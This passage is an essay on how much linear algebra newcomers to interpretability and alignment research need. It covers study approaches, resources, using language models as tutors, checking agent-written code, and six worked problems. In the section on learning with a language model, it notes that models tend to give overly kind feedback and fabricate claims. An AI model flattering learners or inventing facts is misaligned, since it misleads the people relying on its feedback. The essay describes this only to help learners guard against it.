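The choice depends on its assumptions holding. The numbers above were picked to make the two concepts perpendicular under the covariance of the vocabulary, and real pairs of concepts may not be. Most people who use probes and steering vectors never have to make this choice. The survey found that a substantial share of earlier work assumes the linear representation hypothesis to justify its tools. A newcomer can apply the distinction in practice by testing a probe's direction before using it to steer, and that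 is enough for a lot of work.

### Estimating averages at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center needs more advanced mathematics because it is trying to estimate a network's average output without random sampling. In its MATS stream, it also suggests estimating the permanents of matrices.

A neuron that computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables, has an average output of exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A short integral gives this result, because 3x + 4y is normal with a standard deviation of 5. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.29. If the inputs were correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the standard deviation of 3x + 4y would be √(wᵀΣw), where w = (3, 4). So far, the only linear algebra needed is matrix products. But the neuron's outputs no longer follow a normal distribution, so the next layer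 needs an approximation, and small errors may grow from layer to layer.

The permanent has the same formula as the determinant but with only plus signs. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), the determinant is 6 − 4 = 2 and the permanent is 6 + 4 = 10. Gaussian elimination finds large determinants quickly, but as Knill notes, nobody knows an efficient way to compute permanents. Permanents are therefore a good test of whether reasoning about a matrix's structure can do better than sampling.

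The center also offers philosophical and experimental projects, including one on how informal mathematical arguments could help detect when a network is behaving abnormally. Its mentors come from fields such as set theory, computational complexity and statistical physics, so linear algebra is only a small part of their expertise.

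## How should a newcomer study it, and when is it enough?

Few newcomers need as much mathematics as the Alignment Research Center's staff do. Experienced people disagree about whether newcomers should learn what they need before starting research or while doing it.

### Prepare first or start early?

Nanda wants people to learn the basics within his one-month limit and pick up the rest while doing research. He argues that a project shows people which gaps matter and gives them a reason to fill them. In his 2025 advice, he says a common mistake among academics is reading for months before writing any code. He thinks it's fine to pause a project for half a day to learn some background.

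In *Study Guide*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, recommends "studying a lot" and expects most alignment researchers to disagree. He traces his main ideas to many fields, and argues that if the obvious tools were enough to understand a problem, someone would already have done so. He went through linear algebra many times, in three textbooks, two courses, and then two more courses on linear systems. Of these, he strongly recommends only Stephen Boyd's lectures on linear dynamical systems, after a first course or two.

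Wentworth isn't quite Nanda's opposite, though. He prefers breadth to depth, often skips prerequisites, and says his advice is definitely not for everyone. A commenter on *Study Guide* defended foundations more firmly, arguing that people should learn mathematics in the right order because advanced ideas often build on earlier ones.

Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a four-week course with "more math and less coding" than ARENA. Its organisers look mainly for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. For the later programmes described in Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), they select people on "estimated mathematical strength". This emphasis on mathematics seems reasonable for a course that covers topics such as singular learning theory and mathematical models of ideal agents in one day each, since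 someone who needed a week to learn what a Hessian is would miss five topics.

Even so, the requirements may be less strict than they sound. One applicant had taken university courses in calculus and probability, and had studied linear algebra and real analysis independently. The organisers replied that this would probably have been enough for the April 2026 cohort, which had 16 places and 40 applicants. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course that suggests Iliad's curriculum as reading, has no formal prerequisites.

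Learners' accounts give some support to starting early. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, the software engineer Jay Bailey regrets spending time during a MATS fellowship on improving a weakness in mathematics. Bailey later worked through Axler's textbook while moving into interpretability, and found it far slower and more rigorous than necessary, though it taught Bailey what a basis really is. The linear algebra was useful, but it wasn't enough in a two-week research sprint. After a teammate decided that the two should work separately, Bailey didn't know how to continue and gave up a couple of days later.

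*My experience building mathematical ML skills with a course* describes taking a university course of about 40 lectures on the theory of machine learning in 2023. The course made research papers less intimidating. But the student found the course hard, despite getting an A, and decided that theoretical alignment was probably a bad fit. A classmate who worked as a language-processing developer dropped out. The student now suggests that newcomers start with programming, deep learning, and basic probability and linear algebra, partly because people who struggle with an advanced course may wrongly conclude that they can't do alignment research.

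Knowing advanced mathematics doesn't remove the need to understand the research either. In *AI chased me from academia*, a physicist describes visiting the Alignment Research Center in 2023 to work on approximating permanents of random matrices. The physicist was ready to do the mathematics but couldn't explain how it related to AI safety, and kept losing track of the connection for two more years. The center uses advanced tools, including tensor networks and methods from statistical physics, so learning them can still make sense if you want to work there.

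These three people's recollections don't show what would have happened with different preparation. They do fit the idea that the two sides mostly advise different people. Wentworth wants to invent theories, and Nanda mostly trains people to run experiments.

Where the advice really conflicts, the best choice depends largely on whether people notice their own gaps. Someone who has never heard of SVD will notice when the term comes up in a paper and can stop to learn it, but someone who wrongly believes that every change of basis preserves angles may never find out. This is the weak point of learning as you go, though more preparation doesn't fully solve it. Elhage and colleagues knew the subject well and still published a diagram with a mistake about matrix norms.

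### Which resources cover what

Nanda and Smith recommend 3Blue1Brown's videos or Axler's textbook, though by 2025 Nanda was naming only the videos. 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* (2016) has 16 animated chapters, none of them on SVD or orthonormal bases, so a newcomer could finish the series and still fail Nanda's check on SVD. The series covers matrices as maps better, and its chapter on nonsquare matrices is especially relevant to attention heads.

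Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is free to download and covers SVD, at greater length in the fourth edition than in earlier ones. But it is meant for a second course, has few applications, and reaches SVD only after vector spaces, linear maps, eigenvectors and inner products. Axler also gives solutions to its more than 750 exercises only to instructors, so someone studying alone has to do without them.

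Gilbert Strang's recorded MIT lectures use explicit matrices and spend several sessions on projections and orthonormal bases, which makes them a good supplement to the videos. They cover SVD and change of basis only near the end. His later course on matrix methods for data analysis and machine learning covers SVD much sooner, but is meant for students who already know some linear algebra.

Callum McDougall's *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* fills the main gap in the videos. It explains SVD as rotations and scalings, a way to approximate a matrix, a solution to least-squares problems, and a description of which information a matrix preserves. Readers who already know the definition can get most of the benefit from the summary. A commenter warns that SVD always returns an answer, even when it is the wrong tool.

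| Resource | Study first | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown | Chapters 1–4, 7–9, 13 and 14, on vectors, maps, lost dimensions, dot products, change of basis and eigenvectors; chapter 6 for the geometry of determinants | Cross products, Cramer's rule, the shortcut for 2 × 2 eigenvalues, abstract vector spaces |
| Axler | Chapters 1–3 and 5–7, using chapter 4 on polynomials for reference | Chapter 8 on operators on complex spaces, chapter 9 on determinants |
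| Strang's MIT lectures | Column spaces and rank, projections, orthonormal bases, eigenvectors, SVD, change of basis | Determinant formulas, differential equations, Jordan form |
| *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* | The summary, then input and output directions, and lost information | The proofs in the appendices |

The Computing Research Association's *Math for AI NSF LEVEL UP AI Workshop Recommendations* (2026) divides linear algebra in a similar way. Its core topics include bases, linear transformations, matrix decompositions and a geometric intuition for eigenvectors, and it lists all other linear algebra as a desirable elective. The recommendations are for AI students in general, so they are only indirect evidence about what to skip before interpretability research.

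### Learning with a language model

Learners can't use any of these resources to check whether they have understood an idea, and Nanda finds language models most useful for this. In 2025 he suggested giving a model the text of "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and asking it for exercises on a transformer's internals. Learners can also explain ideas such as change of basis in their own words and ask the model what they got wrong.

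Nanda warned that language models tend to give feedback that is too kind. He suggests pretending that someone else wrote the explanation and wants brutal criticism, so that finding faults becomes the way to please the user. This could also lead the model to invent faults. A learner can test for both problems by submitting one correct explanation and one with a deliberate mistake, and seeing whether the model criticizes only the second.

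Models' answers can also contain fabricated claims. Nanda advises putting the same question to several models and using one to assess another's answer, because a point that appears independently in several answers is probably not fabricated. Linear algebra allows a better check, because a small example can often refute a false claim. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that every change of basis preserves singular values. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has singular values 1 and 0. If we change basis so that the first coordinate of every vector doubles, the matrix of the same map has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and its largest singular value is 2.

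Nanda expected this advice to become outdated quickly, and the models he named are already old. How learners use a model may matter more than which one they choose. He told those working through ARENA to use a chatbot only as a tutor and not to copy its code, since the goal was to learn rather than to complete exercises.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial published four months later, supports that distinction. In it, 52 engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The group with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes earlier, a gap Anthropic equates to nearly two letter grades. They also didn't finish the coding significantly faster. The biggest gap was in debugging, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The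 group without AI ran into three times as many errors while coding and probably learned from fixing them.

Some participants had the assistant generate code and then checked that they understood it. They averaged 86%, the highest score of any group. That's encouraging, but they chose to work this way, so they may have been more careful or more curious than the others. There can't have been many of them in a trial of 52 people.

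The results on AI and learning also vary with the task. Reyes reports a randomised experiment in higher education in which generative AI improved learning, partly because students spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. Neither experiment tested linear algebra. They suggest that AI helps when it frees time for what a student is trying to learn, and does harm when it does that work for them. Someone studying projections can probably delegate the plotting code safely, but not the working out of the first few projections.

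### If an agent writes the code

Kaieda struggled most with array shapes in ARENA, and coding agents now handle most of that work. In 2025 Nanda already regarded AI as a core part of writing research code, though he recommended reimplementing key experiments by hand if a model had mostly written them. A newcomer today has less reason to memorise einsum's notation or practise computing an SVD on paper, but someone still has to decide whether the results make sense.

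Linear algebra provides quick ways to check an agent's code. Suppose the code removes the direction (3, 4) but leaves out the division by the direction's squared length. It then turns (3, 1) into (−36, −51). A researcher who knows what ablation should do can ask for the dot product of the result with (3, 4), which should be 0 but here is −312. Another check is to run the ablation twice, since the second run should change nothing if the code is correct.

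Agents can write tests like these, and often do. The harder cases are those where correct code answers a badly posed question. If a researcher asks which keys in an attention head are perpendicular, an agent can compute every angle correctly and pass all its tests, even though those angles depend on how the model happens to be stored. A good agent might point this out, but a researcher who doesn't know what a change of basis preserves would have to accept the warning on trust or ignore it.

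People who understand the linear algebra can also improve on an agent's work. When GPT-6 Astra edited a small model's weights, ZhiW and co-authors recognised the edit as steering and trained a better version. They had to read a formula but didn't have to write the code. I suspect that agents will keep reducing how much calculation newcomers need to practise, and that the ideas in Nanda and Smith's core list will stay useful longest.

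### Six problems to try

These problems are meant to expose gaps that people don't notice. They need no computer and are best tried without a chatbot. Nobody has tested whether scores on such problems predict good research, so a wrong answer justifies spending perhaps half a day on one topic, but not postponing a first project. Someone who can solve all six and explain the answers probably knows enough linear algebra to start a project.

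1. Remove the direction v = (1, 2, 2) from the activation x = (4, 1, 6). What happens if you do it again?
2. Someone doubles the first coordinate of every residual stream vector and rewrites a head's OV matrix to match. Which of these can change: the lengths of vectors, whether two vectors are perpendicular, and the matrix's rank, eigenvalues and singular values? Which can change if the new coordinates come from a rotation instead?
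3. A residual stream has 512 dimensions. One head's OV matrix has rank 32 and a later head's has rank 64. What is the highest possible rank of the product of the two matrices? And of their sum? Could the product be zero?
4. A matrix has two singular values. The first is 10, with input direction (0.6, 0.8) and output direction (0.8, −0.6). The second is 0.1, with input direction (0.8, −0.6) and output direction (0.6, 0.8). What does the matrix do to (4, −3)? If you know the output only to within 0.01 in each output direction, how accurately can you recover the input?
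5. A model has a stream of 1,024 numbers and 16 attention heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers. You run it on 3 texts of 20 tokens. What are the shapes of one head's queries, of all the attention weights in a layer, of one head's OV matrix, and of what the layer's heads add to the stream?
6. A researcher reports three findings about French text: the third entry of a head's value vector is always positive, the 300th entry of the residual stream is large, and the 300th neuron of an MLP is active. Which of these depend on an arbitrary choice of basis?

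### Answers, and what to study after a mistake

**Problem 1.** The dot products are x · v = 18 and v · v = 9, so the projection is 2v = (2, 4, 4) and the remainder is (2, −3, 2). The remainder's dot product with v is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, so removing v again changes nothing. If you got (−14, −35, −30), you forgot to divide by v · v. The best remedy is 3Blue1Brown's chapter on dot products, followed by Strang's lectures on projections.

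**Problem 2.** Lengths, perpendicularity and singular values can change. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. Rank and eigenvalues stay the same under any change of basis, and a rotation preserves everything on the list. Someone who missed this difference should watch the chapter on change of basis and then read Axler's chapter on inner product spaces.

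**Problem 3.** The product has rank at most 32, since the later head can't restore dimensions that the earlier one has discarded. The sum can have rank up to 32 + 64 = 96. The product is zero if everything the first head writes lies in directions the second maps to zero, which means the first head doesn't affect the second in this way. A reader who gets this wrong could go back to 3Blue1Brown's chapters on column space, null space and nonsquare matrices.

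**Problem 4.** The vector (4, −3) is 5 times the second input direction, so the matrix sends it to 5 × 0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4). Recovering an input means dividing by the singular values, so an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.001 along the first direction but grows to 0.1 along the second. Anyone who found this hard would benefit from reading McDougall on input and output directions and on lost information. Multiplying out the two rank-1 terms also helps, because it shows the matrix they form.

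**Problem 5.** The queries have shape 3 × 20 × 64, the attention weights 3 × 16 × 20 × 20, the OV matrix 1,024 × 1,024, and the addition to the stream 3 × 20 × 1,024. (Libraries may order the axes differently.) The OV matrix has no axis for the texts because it doesn't depend on them. Studying more linear algebra probably won't fix mistakes here. Nanda and Smith suggest doing the first third of a set of 100 NumPy exercises, preferably in PyTorch. Writing out a small transformer will help more.

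**Problem 6.** The first finding is arbitrary. If you flip the signs of the third row of V and the third column of O, the entry becomes negative but the head writes the same thing as before. The second is partly arbitrary. Some direction in the stream may well track French, but the model's matrix operations don't single out the 300th axis, so the researcher should check whether other directions track it as well. The neuron is different because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes its axis part of the computation. If all three findings seemed equally solid, it would help to reread the discussion of privileged bases in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", then look for a rotation or sign change that would undermine a claim in the next paper you read.
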